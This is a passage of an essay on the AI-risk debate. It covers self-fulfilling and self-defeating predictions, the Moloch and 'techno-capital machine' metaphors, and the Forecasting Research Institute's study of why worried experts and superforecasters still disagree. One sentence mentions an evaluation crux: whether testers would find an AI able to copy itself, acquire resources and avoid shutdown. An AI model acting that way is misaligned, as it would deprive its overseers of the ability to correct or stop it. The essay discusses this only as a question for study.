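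Predictions don't all affect the world in the same way. Fear of a bank failure can cause one, but fear of a comet has no effect on the comet. Some warnings prevent what they predict. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out in 1987, and the layer was not destroyed. Which kind of prediction "AI may kill us" is depends on how AI might come to kill us. If the danger comes from models imitating stories, cheerful stories will help. If it comes from an AI pursuing a goal that its makers failed to specify properly, cheerful stories won't help, but a warning might.

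So calling pessimism an act still leaves the question of whether it is true. Shouting "fire" in a theatre is also an act, and whether someone should do it depends mainly on whether there is a fire.

Hyperstition also causes a problem for the optimists who rely on it. Verdon said on X that he and his friends set out to engineer a viral culture that would "hyperstitially induce" growth and progress. Suppose a friend praises every restaurant you are about to visit because he thinks praise will help you enjoy the meal. It may work, but you learn nothing about the food from it. In the same way, the more an accelerationist chooses his forecasts for their effect, the less reason anyone has to believe them. Pessimists face the same temptation, since someone who thinks fear will save lives has a motive to exaggerate.

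Hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's statement to Hsu that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". He could say that our beliefs affect how we get to the future but not where we end up, and he does say that we can avoid unnecessary suffering on the way. But then people can steer to some extent, and he and his critics are arguing about how.

### A demon and a machine

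In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens, discussed a short film about the AI race. The episode's title gives the race the demon's name before the listener has heard anything about the race itself. Alexander could say that the demon is useful because it plainly doesn't exist, but a film-maker who wants to show Moloch has to put something on screen, and it is hard to show a demon without making it look as though it wants something.

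Blaming the race on a demon can make the people who work for AI companies look like its worshippers, and make negotiation seem pointless. The model of the race that the institute produced with KU Leuven implies that changing the payoffs or improving trust could help. This explanation is less frightening than Moloch, but it gives governments something they can act on.

The machine image misleads in a different way. People design machines for a purpose and repair them when they stop. Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" therefore makes a regulator sound like someone jamming it. It also suggests that the economy has a purpose, although no one designed it. But the image gives individuals a larger role than the demon does. Verdon tells young people that their jobs are tasks in the machine and that they could be its programmers, and he says he has coached a few into starting companies.

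Verdon also goes beyond the language of machines. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he accuses his opponents of building a god in the human image, while his side builds "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". This is partly a joke, but a god that created us sounds like something we should obey, and a physical law doesn't. Each side now has a supernatural being, and the two seem to represent much the same thing.

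One can test any of these sentences by rewriting it without the image. "Moloch made Anthropic drop its pledge" becomes "Anthropic dropped its pledge because it feared falling behind rivals that hadn't made one", which someone could check against what the company said and what its rivals did. "The machine rewards useful work" becomes "firms grow when people pay for what they sell", which is mostly true but omits harms such as pollution. "The thermodynamic god wants us to expand" can't be rewritten this way, because the claim depends on the god having a desire.

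### An experiment in disagreeing well

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to argue carefully about AI risk for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Eleven were experts worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Both groups read the same material, discussed it, explained each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

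At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, so the worried participant's estimate was still more than a hundred times higher.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or made too little effort. The groups mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed about the longer term and, to some extent, about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for an exception, while the worried group thought a new kind of intelligence was such an exception. Their median estimates were much closer when they were asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at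 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

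A hypothetical example shows how even a good crux can leave most of a disagreement in place. Ann puts the risk at 20 percent. She thinks the answer to the crux is equally likely to be yes or no, and would move to 25 percent on a yes and 15 percent on a no. Ben puts the risk at 1 percent. He thinks a yes has a 20 percent chance, and would move to 5 percent on a yes and to zero on a no. They are now 19 points apart. A no would narrow the gap to 15 points, but a yes would widen it to 20, even though both would be more worried.

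The study gives reason to doubt that factual disputes are easy to settle. Its participants presumably all wanted to avoid a catastrophe, and they still didn't converge. But there were only 22 of them, and the sceptics weren't accelerationists. They doubted that disaster was likely, but they didn't argue that machines ought to replace us. So the study covers only the factual half of the dispute between Alexander's side and Verdon's, and a debate with committed accelerationists would probably go worse.

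In 2025 the institute checked some forecasts from its larger 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace, the superforecasters by more, which gives sceptics a reason to trust their sense of what is normal a little less. The result doesn't show that the worried group is right about catastrophe, because someone can be wrong about how soon machines will solve hard problems and still be right that people will keep control of them.

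Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who has made videos about Moloch, is trying a shorter format. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, her two guests began with an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution that neither had started with. She calls the format experimental, and one conversation can't show whether it works better than Leahy's three hours with Verdon.

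Having each side argue the other's case should at least make it harder to slip from claims about what will happen to claims about what should happen. To argue Verdon's case, Leahy would have to decide whether he was defending a forecast that markets keep AI friendly or a preference for intelligence over people. Verdon would have to argue that friendship is worth keeping even if it slows growth, and explaining how friendship evolved wouldn't be enough.
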